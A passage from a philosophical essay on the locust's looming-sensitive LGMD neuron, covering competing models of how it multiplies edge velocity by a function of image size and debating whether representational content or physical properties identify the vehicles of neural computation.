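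Stripes drifting slowly outwards activated lateral inhibition. They reduced firing early in the approach but had no effect once the square was more than about 23 degrees across, and they barely shifted the peak. Feedforward inhibition required a pattern that appeared abruptly for 50 milliseconds, which reduced firing even when the neuron was highly active. The experimenters then injected picrotoxin, which blocks the receptors at the LGMD's inhibitory synapses. The response lasted much longer and its peak rate nearly doubled. On average, firing began to exceed its normal level when the image reached 23.3 degrees, close to the size at which lateral inhibition stopped working. Feedforward inhibition therefore holds back the excitation over most of the approach, and it acts on the LGMD itself.

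For the last step, the experimenters used tetrodotoxin, which blocks the sodium channels that neurons need to produce spikes. Applying it near the spike initiation zone abolished the spikes but left the peak voltage unchanged. It also delayed the rise in voltage by more than 150 milliseconds on average, so the sodium channels do more than convert voltage into spikes. In 7 of 10 neurons, the firing rate rose roughly as the third power of the voltage, which is close to but not exactly exponential over the range the neuron uses.

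### Where the logarithm arises

These tests did not show where the logarithm comes from. To find its source, Jones and Gabbiani (2012), in *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree of a Collision-Sensitive Neuron*, traced the excitatory signal from the eye. They darkened single facets of the eye at different rates, to mimic an edge passing at different speeds, and recorded from photoreceptors, cells in the next layer and the LGMD. From these recordings they worked out how each stage would respond to a whole looming square.

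The excitation reaching the LGMD grew roughly as edge velocity raised to a power between two and three, rather than logarithmically. Doubling the velocity therefore multiplied the excitation by about four to eight. The growth was this steep partly because a larger image has longer edges, which cross more facets at once.

Jones and Gabbiani then fed these inputs into a simulation of the LGMD, because they couldn't record from its finer dendrites. In the simulation, the logarithm arose inside the dendrites. An excitatory synapse opens channels in the membrane, and the current through them depends on how far the membrane's voltage is from the *reversal potential*, the voltage at which the current would stop. As thousands of synapses become active, the voltage climbs towards that limit and each additional synapse raises it less.

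A cell with a single compartment shows the effect. Suppose it rests 70 millivolts below the excitatory reversal potential. If the excitatory conductance, which is how easily current flows through the open channels, is g times the conductance of the resting membrane, it raises the voltage by 70 × g/(1 + g) millivolts. Conductances of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 raise it by about 14, 23, 35, 47 and 56 millivolts. Each doubling adds between 9 and 12 millivolts, whereas a logarithm would add the same amount each time.

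The scheme still works even though the excitation follows a power of the velocity, because the logarithm of ψ to the power n is n times the logarithm of ψ. But it means that no stage Jones and Gabbiani examined carried a signal proportional to edge velocity, although edge velocity is one of the two terms in the formula.

The simulation is good evidence that the LGMD's membrane could take a logarithm, but only indirect evidence that the living cell does so. A logarithmic curve fitted the simulated voltages only moderately well, explaining 75 to 84 per cent of their variation. The inhibitory inputs were based on earlier data and simplifying assumptions, and their effect on the voltage followed an S-shaped curve instead of growing in proportion to image size. Even so, the simulated firing peaked 14.7 milliseconds after the image reached 23.7 degrees, whatever the ratio of the object's size to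 its speed.

### Whether the network does the work

Bermúdez i Badia, Bernardet and Verschure (2010), in *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*, doubt that the LGMD multiplies. They point out that the formula takes size and velocity as inputs but doesn't specify how the locust's visual system would extract them from an image. The uniqueness proof doesn't resolve this problem, because it assumes that the firing rate depends on those two variables.

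Their alternative is a model of the pathway from the eye to the LGMD, built from standard units that add up their inputs and respond above a threshold. None of the units multiplies. The cells that excite the LGMD respond most when edges fall at a certain distance on either side of them, so a square excites them most when it is the right size. This spacing sets the threshold size. When the modellers changed it to 25, 29 and 36 degrees, the timing of the peak changed as the straight line would predict. The model also matched the timing for discs and textured squares. Its firing correlated at 0.98 with the product formula, and it steered a fast robot away from collisions.

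When an image's edges move at a constant velocity, ψ is fixed, and the product formula predicts a firing rate that declines as the image grows, whereas the network model predicts a peak at the preferred size. Hatsopoulos and colleagues recorded responses to such images in 1995. According to Keil, in *Emergence of Multiplication in a Biophysical Model of a Wide-Field Visual Neuron* (2011), the firing rose sharply at the start and then declined, which is closer to the product formula. The effect of picrotoxin also counts against a threshold that comes from the excitatory wiring alone, since blocking inhibition should then have made little difference to when the firing ended. It is weaker evidence against the network model, which also includes inhibition onto the LGMD. Jones and Gabbiani's recordings do not settle the matter either. Jones and Gabbiani darkened one facet at a time and assumed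 that the responses to many facets add, so they could have missed the interactions on which the network model depends.

Keil himself proposes a third account, in which the inhibition divides. Inhibitory synapses can open channels that hardly change the voltage of a resting neuron but let excitatory current leak away. In a simplified version of Keil's model, the voltage is proportional to

θ′/(β + θ′ + (γθ)³),

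where θ′ is the rate at which the image grows, β is the leakiness of the resting membrane and γ sets the strength of the inhibition. There is no exponential and no separate multiplying step. Keil fitted the model and the product formula to about 30 published recordings and found the fits about equally good. A later model, from Keil (2015), in *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes*, derives an approximate power law like the one in the denominator from many noisy inputs, each with its own threshold.

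Three quite different mechanisms produce nearly the same firing rates. The experiments with drugs and backgrounds favour accounts in which excitation and inhibition combine inside the LGMD, as they do in both the logarithmic mechanism and Keil's division. The peak at a fixed angle is much better established than any explanation for it.

### Responses that size and velocity do not explain

The product formula applies to a solid object on a plain background, but the LGMD's response depends on more than an object's size and edge velocity. Dewell and Gabbiani (2018) showed that the neuron is sensitive to whether the parts of a stimulus fit together as a single approaching object, and that this selectivity disappears when the same ion channels are blocked. *Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection* (Dewell, Zhu and colleagues, 2022)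 traced the selectivity to the fan of dendrites, where inputs that respond to darkening form a map of the visual field. Two stimuli could therefore have the same θ and ψ at every moment and still produce different firing rates.

More recent studies use more complex stimuli than single squares. *Responses of a locust visual interneuron correlate with simple and compound object motion* (2025) extends the DCMD recordings to objects that move vertically or change course. *Background optic flow modulates responses of multiple descending interneurons to object motion in locusts* (2025) reports that the image motion created by an animal's own movement alters how several neurons, including the DCMD, respond to moving objects. Qin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Bio-Inspired Research Paradigm of Collision Perception Neurons Enabling Neuro-Robotic Integration*, review the circuit's use in robots.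 It continues to interest engineers because the locust detects collisions quickly with only a few hundred thousand visual neurons.

### Quantities and units at each stage

The LGMD's formula relates stimulus quantities to a neural quantity. The table lists these quantities in the order the signal passes through the system, then the constants that connect them.

| Stage | Quantity | Unit | Belongs to |
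|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching object | Half-size, l | centimetres | stimulus |
| Approaching object | Speed, \|v\| | metres per second | stimulus |
| Approaching object | Half-size over speed | milliseconds | stimulus |
| Image on the eye | Angular size, θ | degrees | stimulus |
| Image on the eye | Edge velocity, ψ | degrees per second | stimulus |
| Photoreceptors | Voltage | millivolts | neurons that feed the LGMD |
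| Synapses on the LGMD | Conductance | siemens | neuron |
| Synapses on the LGMD | Current | nanoamperes | neuron |
| Dendrites | Voltage | millivolts | neuron |
| Spike initiation zone | Voltage | millivolts | neuron |
| Spike initiation zone | Firing rate | spikes per second | neuron |
| DCMD | Firing rate | spikes per second | neuron |
| Constant | Threshold angle | degrees | stimulus, but its value differs between neurons |
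| Constant | α | none | follows from the threshold angle |
| Constant | Delay, δ | milliseconds | runs from an event in the stimulus to one in the neuron |

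## Whether content can identify the looming neuron's vehicles

According to the semantic account, what the LGMD computes depends partly on what its activity represents. Applying the account to this neuron requires explaining what that activity represents and how its content picks out the states on which the neuron computes. Fresco and colleagues appear to be the only philosophers who have discussed the indeterminacy of computation in the LGMD, and they take no position on what the neuron represents. No published work seems to use content to identify its vehicles. This section therefore extends arguments about other simple detectors, mainly in toads and crickets, to the LGMD.

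### Six contents and the vehicles they would pick out

When a bird dives at a locust, the LGMD fires a burst of spikes. The burst could represent several things, and these possible contents correspond to different parts of the burst.

| Possible content | Part of the activity that fits it best |
|---|---|
| a dark patch is expanding | any firing above the resting rate |
| the image has reached a certain size, such as 25 degrees | the peak of the firing rate |
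| an object is approaching | the whole burst |
| a collision is coming | the rise in the firing rate |
| a predator is here | the whole burst |
| "jump now" | whatever event in the burst sets off the legs |

None of these fits a single spike, because a moving edge anywhere on the eye can help to cause one.

The word "dark" is probably wrong, because the neuron that drives the DCMD, also called the LGMD-1, responds to objects lighter than their background as well as darker ones. *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* distinguishes it from the LGMD-2, another looming-sensitive neuron close by in the lobula, which responds only to darker objects.

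Image size cannot be the content of a firing rate. The rate rises and then falls, so it passes through most of its values twice. In a neuron with a threshold of 25 degrees, the product formula gives the same rate when the image is 15 degrees across as when it is about 39 degrees across. The rate also depends on the object. At a given image size, the product is five times as large when the object's half-size divided by its speed is 10 milliseconds as when it is 50. The peak corresponds more consistently to a particular image size, but it is not a state that the neuron is in at a moment. A rate is a peak only if it falls afterwards, so a cell that receives the spikes can't detect the peak until it has passed.

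Interpreting the burst as "jump now" raises a different problem. A restrained locust flexes its leg just after the firing rate peaks, but a flying locust starts to steer earlier, at about the time the rate passes 50 spikes per second. If the burst contains instructions, "jump" and "steer" correspond to different events in it.

Even "the rate passes 50 spikes per second" is incomplete, because a rate has to be measured over some interval. At 50 spikes per second, the spikes are 20 milliseconds apart on average, so a 10-millisecond window usually contains one spike or none. The content "an object is approaching" doesn't determine whether the window should be 10 milliseconds or 50.

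### How theories of content would choose

The simplest theories, called *causal-informational*, hold that a state represents whatever causes it or reliably accompanies it. Their main weakness is that they make error hard to explain. The LGMD fires at squares growing on a monitor, so on a crude causal theory it represents "approaching object or growing square", and a locust that tries to escape from a monitor hasn't made a mistake. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, reports that philosophers have largely abandoned these theories because of such problems.

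*Teleological* theories also appeal to biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that their proponents usually take a trait's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, a neuron can have the function of signalling something even if it sometimes signals it at the wrong time. Proponents disagree about whether a signal's content depends on the function of the mechanism that produces the signal or of the one that uses it.

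Their standard example is a toad catching prey. Collier (2018) describes the circuit in *Seeing Past Causes*. T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain receive excitation from one group of cells and inhibition from another, and the balance makes them respond to objects with a worm-like shape and movement. When they fire, the toad tries to catch the object. The cells also fire in response to the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which tastes bad to toads and is not among their prey.

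Karen Neander, who looks at how the signal arises, thinks T5.2 firing represents something worm-like, because the cells have the function of responding to things of that shape. On her view, a toad that snaps at a red earthworm has seen it correctly. Ruth Millikan, who looks at how the signal is used, would assign it a content such as "food", because the presence of food explains why snapping helped the toad's ancestors. On her view, the toad has made a mistake. Collier thinks T5.2 firing has both contents, because its function is to correlate with both worm-like things and prey. "Worm-like" helps explain how the circuit processes an image, and "prey" helps explain why the toad's response is appropriate.

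The same theories disagree about the locust. Neander's approach would probably give a content something like "expanding shape", and Millikan's "collision coming" or "predator". The locusts in the main series of experiments by Gabbiani and colleagues each saw a hundred simulated approaches. The LGMD's response was accurate every time if its content is "expanding shape", and inaccurate every time if its content is "collision coming". Collier could accept both verdicts. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this kind of indeterminacy as one of the main reasons many philosophers think the attempt to explain content in natural terms may fail.

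A closer comparison is the cricket neuron AN2, which Artiga describes in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*. It receives signals from auditory cells tuned to ultrasound and makes the cricket steer away. Artiga argues that activity in AN2 represents bats, and that attributing this content helps to explain the cricket's behaviour. Experiments have found that AN2's firing is necessary and sufficient for the steering. The evidence about the LGMD is weaker, since about 20 other neurons in the lobula also respond to looming.

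Most philosophers who have written about such detectors, unlike Artiga, don't regard them as genuine representations. This creates a difficulty for the semantic account that is separate from indeterminacy. If the LGMD represents nothing, the account implies that it computes nothing, although physiologists treat it as one of the clearest examples of computation in a single cell. Shagrir can reduce the difficulty because he requires only a very modest kind of content, which need not be mental. But a defender of the semantic account who holds that the LGMD computes needs some liberal view of representation like Artiga's.

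Robert Cummins understood functions without appeal to history. A part has a function if its capacity to do something helps to explain what the larger system can do. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, uses this *causal-role* notion to define neural representation. A neural component represents something, relative to an explanation, if it can track that thing and the explanation appeals to this capacity. For example, nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that tracks head velocity. They represent head velocity relative to the explanation of how the eyes stay on a target while the head turns.

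On Hacohen's view, the LGMD's content depends on what a scientist is explaining. If the scientist is explaining when the firing peaks, the peak represents an angular size, and if the scientist is explaining escape, the burst represents an approaching object. Hacohen accepts this dependence and thinks it matches neuroscientific practice. It is more of a problem for a semantic account of computation, because the vehicles and the computation would then also depend on what the scientist wanted to explain.

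Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, also uses causal-role functions but offers a rule for choosing one content. A state's function limits which items in the environment are candidates, and the state represents the candidate with which it shares the most *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

The LGMD's peak is informative about image size. In the neuron with the smallest error, it marked the moment when the image reached 24 degrees to within about 6 milliseconds for fast approaches and 31 for slow ones. But across the same range of approaches, the peak came from about 20 to 200 milliseconds before collision. From the time of the peak alone, we can therefore estimate when the image reached 24 degrees much more precisely than when the object will arrive.

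This result depends on the mixture of objects the locust meets. If everything that approached it had the same ratio of half-size to speed, the peak would be equally informative about the angle and the collision. By a general theorem, if one thing affects a signal only through another, the signal can't carry more information about the first than about the second. An approaching object affects the LGMD's visual response only through the image on the eye, so the response always carries at least as much information about the image as about the object. The theory's answer therefore depends heavily on how it restricts the candidates. If the capacity to explain is escape, collisions may be the only relevant candidates, in which case the theory gives a different answer.

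These disagreements have little effect on which states count as vehicles. "Worm-like" and "prey" are rival contents of the same T5.2 firing, and "approaching object" and "predator" are rival contents of the same burst. Artiga notes that, strictly speaking, the representations are certain patterns of a detector's activity, but the theories don't tell us how to find those patterns. They take a state as given and specify what it represents. This is especially clear in Fred Dretske's theory, in which content explains why a certain internal state came to cause a certain movement. Dretske allows such explanations only for states that acquired their role through learning, which excludes innate detectors. Artiga argues against him that the same model explains why AN2 firing makes a cricket turn. On either view, the explanation assumes that the state has already been identified.

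### Birds and swarm neighbours

If content helps to fix the LGMD's computation, changing the content without changing the neuron should sometimes change what the neuron computes. Imagine two populations of locusts with physically identical LGMDs and motor systems. In one population the only looming objects are birds, and in the other they are locusts in the same swarm that might collide with them. A use-based theory of content could say that, after enough generations, the burst means "predator" in the first population and "neighbour about to hit me" in the second.

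The neurons still behave identically, and the product formula applies equally well in both populations. On Tyler Burge's view of computation, the populations might perform different computations because their states have different contents. Egan would say that they perform the same computation. Shagrir would agree in this case, since he thinks a change of subject matter makes no difference as long as the same physical states still share a content.

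Shagrir would count a change only if it regroups the states. Suppose a third population lives among both birds and other locusts. The other locusts approach slowly and produce moderate firing, while the birds dive fast and produce strong firing. Moderate and strong firing then have different contents, at least on a correlational theory of content. In the first population, which meets only birds, some birds are slow and others fast, so both levels of firing represent birds. By Shagrir's rule, moderate and strong firing are then one computational state in the first population and two in the third, although the neurons are physically identical.

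The semantic account needs an example like this, but the example depends on what the rest of the locust does. If the motor centres in both populations produce the same escape whether the firing is moderate or strong, nothing in the locusts of the third population distinguishes neighbours from birds. The regrouping would then disappear, because a theory that derives content from use would give moderate and strong firing the same content, something like "object about to hit me", which is what makes the escape useful in either case.

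Alternatively, the motor centres in the third population might have evolved to ignore moderate firing. In that case, use does distinguish the two contents. But the motor centres are no longer physically the same, and a physiologist could find the difference by recording the firing rate at which they start to respond.

Shagrir could insist on the correlational theory. He gives content priority over movement in his example of a device that sorts apples from oranges while its arm responds to something else. But he does so because scientists explain how the device sorts fruit, and the locusts in the third population don't sort birds from neighbours. Treating moderate and strong firing as two computational states because they have different causes would attribute to the locust a distinction it never uses.

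A population's history raises another problem for teleological versions of the account. If a locust moved from the first population to the second, its LGMD would keep the function that selection had given it, so it would still mean "predator" in a place with no predators. Its descendants' LGMDs might eventually acquire the other content. If that changed the computation, it would do so without any change that an electrode could detect.

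### Adding voltages and multiplying velocities

The LGMD might seem to offer better evidence for the semantic account, because physiologists say it multiplies even though the voltages inside it add. Fresco and colleagues compare the neuron to a black box that receives two voltages and outputs their sum. If the voltages stand for ordinary numbers, the box adds those numbers. If they stand for the logarithms of numbers, it multiplies the numbers, as a slide rule does by adding lengths.

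They apply this to what they call the merge zone, the place in the LGMD where signals from its three dendritic fields come together. The name is a simplification, since the exact site of summation is uncertain. Suppose the edge of an image is moving at 100 degrees per second and the image is 25 degrees across. In a neuron with a threshold of 25 degrees, the exponential term for size is about 0.14. The natural logarithms of 100 and 0.14 are about 4.6 and −2.0. On an invented scale of 10 millivolts per logarithmic unit, excitation raises the voltage by 46 millivolts and inhibition lowers it by 20, leaving a net rise of 26. Raising e to the power 2.6 gives about 13.5, which matches 100 × 0.14 apart from a small rounding error.

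Fresco and colleagues think that the merge zone, taken alone, both adds 46 and −20 and multiplies 100 by 0.14. They reject the obvious answer that it only adds, because voltages accumulating in a membrane are a physical process, while addition is an operation on numbers. Calling the process "addition" already requires a way of matching voltages with numbers.

The merge zone can be said to multiply only if its voltages stand for logarithms. This favours the semantic account, but it concerns only how the computation is labelled. On both readings, the voltages are 46, −20 and 26 millivolts, and the same voltages count as different from one another. Content about numbers would therefore settle which arithmetic the merge zone performs without identifying any of the vehicles involved.

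The rest of the neuron provides another way to choose between the readings. The dendrites take a rough logarithm before the merge zone, and the spike initiation zone roughly reverses it. Fresco and colleagues say that this arrangement "taps off" multiplication. They speculate that another arrangement could tap off addition from the same merge zone, perhaps when the locust watches a receding object. They offer no evidence that this happens, but their distinction is useful because experiments can help show which function the whole neuron performs, even though the merge zone on its own remains open to both readings.

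For the whole neuron, multiplication can be defined by how its firing rate depends on its inputs. Suppose an excitatory input produces 20 spikes per second under weak inhibition and 4 under strong inhibition. If the neuron multiplies, doubling the excitation should double both rates, to 40 and 8. If it adds, both rates should rise by the same amount, for example to 40 and 24. An experimenter could run this test without knowing that the inputs are related to velocity or size.

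Gabbiani and colleagues' formula relates the neuron's firing rate to properties of the image, not directly to the neuron's inputs. The statement that "the rate follows the product of edge velocity and a decreasing function of size" describes how a stimulus affects the cell, and it can be true whether or not any signal represents velocity. Jones and Gabbiani found no stage with a signal proportional to edge velocity. If "multiplies velocity by a function of size" is meant to describe the contents of the neuron's inputs, one of those inputs would have to represent velocity, and the obvious candidate, the excitation, represents it only in a distorted form.

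The neuron may not multiply exactly. In most of the neurons tested, the last conversion is closer to a third power than to an exponential, and the cube of a sum is not a product. Keil's model uses division instead. These are reasons to treat "multiplies" as approximate, but they don't make content any more necessary.

Fresco and colleagues recognise Shagrir's objection to appeals to a system's surroundings. If it is indeterminate what the surrounding mechanisms compute, they can't determine what the merge zone computes. Fresco and colleagues answer that the objection fails if the surrounding mechanisms aren't computational, and that otherwise what the merge zone computes may be determined only relative to what the surroundings are taken to compute. The first part of this answer looks promising for the LGMD, because researchers can measure how the excitatory signal flattens in the dendrites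 without deciding what the flattening computes. Fresco and colleagues regard their proposal as compatible with both the semantic and the mechanistic account.

### Whether content and computation depend on each other

Piccinini's charge of circularity applies to anyone who combines the semantic account with a theory that explains content in terms of computation. A state's content would then depend on its computational role, which would itself depend on that content.

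Some of the theories above are more open to this charge than others. On a functional-role theory, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it in relation to other states. If "uses" means "uses in a computation", the theory is circular. Hacohen's theory would have the same problem if a semantic theorist borrowed it for the LGMD. On that theory, the peak represents angular size relative to an explanation of the neuron's timing, and on the leading explanation the neuron computes a product. The peak's content would then presuppose the computation it was supposed to help determine.

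A causal theory avoids this because it refers only to what makes the neuron fire, and a teleological theory avoids it if it refers only to natural selection and behaviour. Coelho Mollo also suggests that defining representation and computation in terms of each other, as William Ramsey does, may be more promising than defining computation by representation alone. Two concepts can depend on each other without either being empty, but neither could then be an independent starting point for the other.

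Shagrir mainly replies that a theory can explain content in terms of computation and still be naturalistic, if it also explains the content of the computational states in natural terms. He adds that the semantic account doesn't require any particular theory of content, or even that every content have a natural explanation. A laptop's states might get their content from its users, and a brain's states from evolution.

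A defender can answer the charge of circularity by combining the semantic account with a teleological theory and explaining content without mentioning computation. But this doesn't explain how content would identify the LGMD's vehicles. The teleological theorist still has to say whether the activity with the function of signalling collisions is a rate above 50 spikes per second, the peak, or the burst.

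The defender might reply that we identify the vehicles and their contents together. We could consider every way of dividing the spike train into states, apply the theory of content to each, and choose the division whose states have the most suitable contents. This is coherent, and neuroscientists may proceed in something like this way. But we would then be choosing among the divisions by the causes, uses and evolutionary history of their states, and calling the result "content" would add nothing to the grouping.

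### Explaining representation by computation

Coelho Mollo proposes to reverse the order of explanation, preferring Marcin Miłkowski's "there is no representation without computation" to Fodor's slogan. He starts from the mechanistic account, on which what a system computes can be specified without mentioning content. On his view, only states that contribute to the system's computations are candidates for being representations. A theory of representation then has to explain why some of these candidates represent and what they represent.

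This has the advantage of excluding many physical states before the question of content arises. Theories that explain representation by resemblance especially need such a limit, because almost anything resembles many other things in some respect. Coelho Mollo points out that glial cells and blood vessels keep the brain working, as fans and batteries keep a computer working, but as far as we know they don't take part in its computations. They are therefore not candidates for representing anything, however well their activity correlates with events in the world.

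The locust experiments allow a similar selection among the properties of a single spike train, although Coelho Mollo doesn't discuss them. Warming the animal shortened its spikes without moving the peak, so spike duration is a poor candidate for a vehicle in the computation that times the peak, while spike timing is a good one. Lowering the contrast reduced the number of spikes, also without moving the peak, so the total number of spikes doesn't matter for this computation either. We can draw these conclusions without deciding whether the locust's neuron represents a bird.

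One difficulty with the reversal is that it moves some of the indeterminacy from content to function. Natural selection presumably favoured locusts that escaped at the right time, but a neuron that multiplied, one that divided and one that inherited its threshold from the cells before it could all have produced those escapes. We therefore can't infer from selection for escape which mathematical function the LGMD has the function of computing. We can learn from the mechanism what it does compute, but the mechanistic account also relies on a system's function to determine when it has computed wrongly. If an object approaches so fast that the firing peaks after the collision, it is unclear whether the neuron has made an error or has correctly computed a function that is useless at such speeds.

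A semantic theorist could further object that perhaps we can only say what the LGMD is for by saying that it detects approaching objects, and detecting sounds like representing. Coelho Mollo could reasonably answer that a smoke alarm also has the function of responding to something, and that we can describe this function by its causes and effects. But he presents his proposal as an outline, not a complete theory. He also agrees that limiting the vehicles solves only part of the problem of content, since we still need a principled way to limit what the vehicles might represent.

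### Finding a vehicle and saying what makes it one

Content has helped physiologists investigate the LGMD. They first identified it as a movement detector and only gradually recognised that it responds best to approaching objects. The content they would have given its spikes changed from "something is moving" to "something is approaching", but nobody concluded that the earlier recordings had been of different spikes. The change did affect what they looked for. Probably no one would have plotted the time of peak firing against half-size over speed without first suspecting that the neuron had something to do with objects on a collision course.

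Artiga argues that attributing content to detectors usefully guides research, and takes this as evidence that they represent. But attributing content could be useful to research even if content is not part of what makes a pattern of spikes a vehicle. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, examine how cognitive scientists identify and justify a system's computational profile in practice, even where the physical dynamics don't determine one. They compare the problem to choosing between theories that fit the same evidence. Knowing that an animal needs to escape from predators can help a scientist choose a computational profile, just as knowing what a part is for helps an engineer take apart an unfamiliar machine.

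In the LGMD, the peak firing rate is the clearest example of the difference between a measure useful to researchers and a vehicle the locust uses. Physiologists singled out the peak because it marks when the image reaches a fixed angle on the eye, and this is probably the best case for saying that content identified a vehicle. The correlation shows that the peak would be useful to any system that could detect it, but physiologists don't yet know whether the locust's motor centres can. If the legs respond instead to the rate passing some fixed value, the peak isn't a vehicle for the locust, even though it is an excellent measure of image size.

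## Whether voltages and firing rates are enough

Physiologists learned most of what they know about the LGMD, a locust neuron, by measuring conductances, voltages and spikes, without first having to agree on what it represents. This might suggest that content is unnecessary for identifying vehicles in general, since neuroscientists already sort neural signals by voltage, spike timing and firing rate. Relying on content also seems impractical if philosophers can't agree on what even this one neuron represents, because identifying vehicles would have to wait for their answer.

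Either complaint could be right without the other. Biologists classify species by ancestry even though it is often hard to establish, so a fact can be essential to a classification and still be hard to use. The colour of a wire is easy to see but irrelevant to what a circuit computes.

### Signals that could run in another material

An account that individuates vehicles without content needs more than a list of voltages. Dewhurst's account of logic gates came close to such a list, so it struggled to count any two gates as equivalent. Piccinini avoids this problem in *Physical Computation* (2015) by requiring a computing system to process its vehicles in a *medium-independent* way. A vehicle is medium-independent if the rule for processing it responds only to differences between its parts along certain dimensions, and to none of its other physical properties. A circuit element responds to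 whether a voltage is high or low, and the element's colour and weight make no difference. Any other material that could vary in enough independent ways could carry the same computation.

The term is older than Piccinini's account. According to Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, John Haugeland used it in 1985 for formal systems such as chess, which two people could play with radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. Football is different, because the size of the field affects the game. Piccinini, in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, credits the idea to Justin Garson, who used it to describe what Edgar Adrian discovered about nerve impulses in the 1920s. (Garson commented that he had read Haugeland's book years before and forgotten that the term was in it.)

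Medium independence is a stronger condition than multiple realisability, which only requires that different mechanisms can do the same job. Mousetraps are multiply realisable, since one can use a spring and another can drop a cage when a laser detects the mouse, but they all have to act on mice. A computation does not have to act on any particular kind of physical thing.

Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that spike trains qualify as vehicles of computation. The rate and timing of spikes work in much the same way throughout the nervous system, whether the stimulus is a sound, a sight or a touch, and a silicon circuit could produce the same patterns. They add that spike trains are neither digital nor analog, because firing rates vary continuously but the trains consist of separate spikes. They conclude that neural computation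 is a distinct kind of computation.

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, rejects both reasons. The similarity between hearing and sight concerns what causes the spikes, whereas medium independence concerns which properties of the spikes the rule responds to. The silicon circuit shows only that spike trains are multiply realisable, and so are corkscrews, which Piccinini counts as medium-dependent. Maley still thinks spike trains pass Piccinini's test, because a neuron's output depends on changes in voltage and not on its other properties, as Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations illustrate. He objects that too many other things pass as well.

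### Lawn sprinklers and locks

Maley's example is an impact sprinkler, which turns in small jerks as it waters a lawn. Its input is water at a certain pressure, its internal state is the position of the nozzle, and its output is water leaving at a certain pressure and speed. Piccinini uses "rule" to mean only a mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs, so the sprinkler follows one. Whether it computes then depends on whether its rule is medium-independent. Maley argues that both ways of deciding this are unsatisfactory.

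Suppose we state the rule in physical units and look for the properties that make a difference. Maley thinks we must use physical units, because a mechanism can respond to 5 volts but not to an abstract "high". The sprinkler's pressure and nozzle position make a difference and its colour doesn't, so the rule responds to only a few physical properties and counts as medium-independent. A cylinder lock is a clearer case, because its input is the pattern of heights cut into a key, and the key's colour and temperature don't matter. By this method, sprinklers, locks, torque wrenches, bicycle gear shifters and the spinning governor that regulates a steam engine all compute, but Piccinini wants his account to exclude such things.

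Suppose instead that we start from an abstract rule, such as "if both inputs are 1, output 1", which is medium-independent by definition. This works for a computer, because its designers chose which voltages would count as 1 and built the circuits accordingly. It excludes the sprinkler, which nobody designed to satisfy such a rule, but it also excludes neurons. Someone has to map the abstract symbols to physical states, and no such mapping exists in nature for a nerve cell. We could stipulate that 50 spikes per second counts as 1, but then our stipulation would make the neuron a computer, when we were supposed to use the account to determine whether it is one.

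Fuentes answers with a version of the mechanistic account that Piccinini published in 2020, which requires both the mechanism and its vehicles to be multiply realisable. A lock described as a cylinder lock fails this test because it must respond to shape. Fuentes accepts that the same lock computes when it is described more broadly, as a device that opens if and only if it receives the right pattern, which is also what a magnetic card reader does. He excludes the sprinkler because its turning speed can vary widely without affecting its function.

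The concession about locks is acceptable, since a lock and a card reader make the same decision. The reply about the sprinkler is weaker, because many neurons would also do their jobs if their firing rates were somewhat different. A simpler answer is that a sprinkler, like a mousetrap, exists to act on a particular kind of thing. Maley notes that a sprinkler could spray fire-fighting chemicals instead of water, but one that delivered no liquid would be useless.

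The dilemma is about which systems compute, and it has much less force against the claim that physical facts can identify vehicles. In the lock, the pins determine which keys count as the same input. A brass key and a steel key with slightly different cuts both turn the cylinder, and we can establish this without asking what the cuts represent. The abstract rule does need a mapping from symbols to states, but that mapping labels physical states that are already distinct.

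### The moth and the bat

Maley's remedy is to keep mechanisms and add representation. He points out that the differential gear that lets a car's wheels turn at different speeds also did arithmetic in mechanical analog computers. The gear has the same parts and follows the same rule in both machines, but he thinks it computes only in the analog computer, because its rotation represents the value of a variable only there.

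Shagrir uses a similar pair of systems to argue that medium independence is necessary for computing but not sufficient. An artificial neural network can solve the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Its units inhibit one another until the network settles into a stable state that corresponds to a solution. A spin glass, a disordered magnetic material, can have the same abstract causal structure and settle in the same way. Physicists who say that the network computes don't say that the magnet does. A defender of content can say this is because the magnet's states represent nothing, and Piccinini can say it is because the magnet has no function. On either explanation, the two systems pass through corresponding states, so the comparison doesn't help decide what fixes the vehicles.

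Maley's own criterion, in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), is that a computing device manipulates physical representations through a mechanism that responds only to the properties that do the representing. If we wipe the top halves off the digits of "86" on a blackboard, we get something like "00", but we haven't computed anything. An electronic computer can store 86 as 1010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. Changing those voltages can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer can't, because the circuit's temperature doesn't represent the number.

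Maley applies this criterion to noctuid moths, using Kenneth Roeder's research. Bats hunt these moths by echolocation, and the moth's hearing organ fires more frequently as the bat's calls get louder. The moth steers away from the source of faint calls, but responds to loud ones with rapid, erratic movements, such as closing its wings completely. Maley says that the moth computes by his criterion because the spike frequency represents how close the bat is, and neural circuits use this frequency to select between the two kinds of escape.

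Maley adds that the frequency might represent the loudness of the sound and not the closeness of the bat. He doesn't have to choose, because the same frequencies set off the same manoeuvres either way. But then the content doesn't identify the vehicle. The evidence that spike frequency is the relevant property is that it rises as the sound gets louder and that the circuits driving the wings respond to it. Anyone applying Maley's criterion needs this evidence before asking whether the mechanism responds only to the property that does the representing. Content then determines whether the process counts as computing at all, as it did with the two gears.

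### Sheep on a hillside

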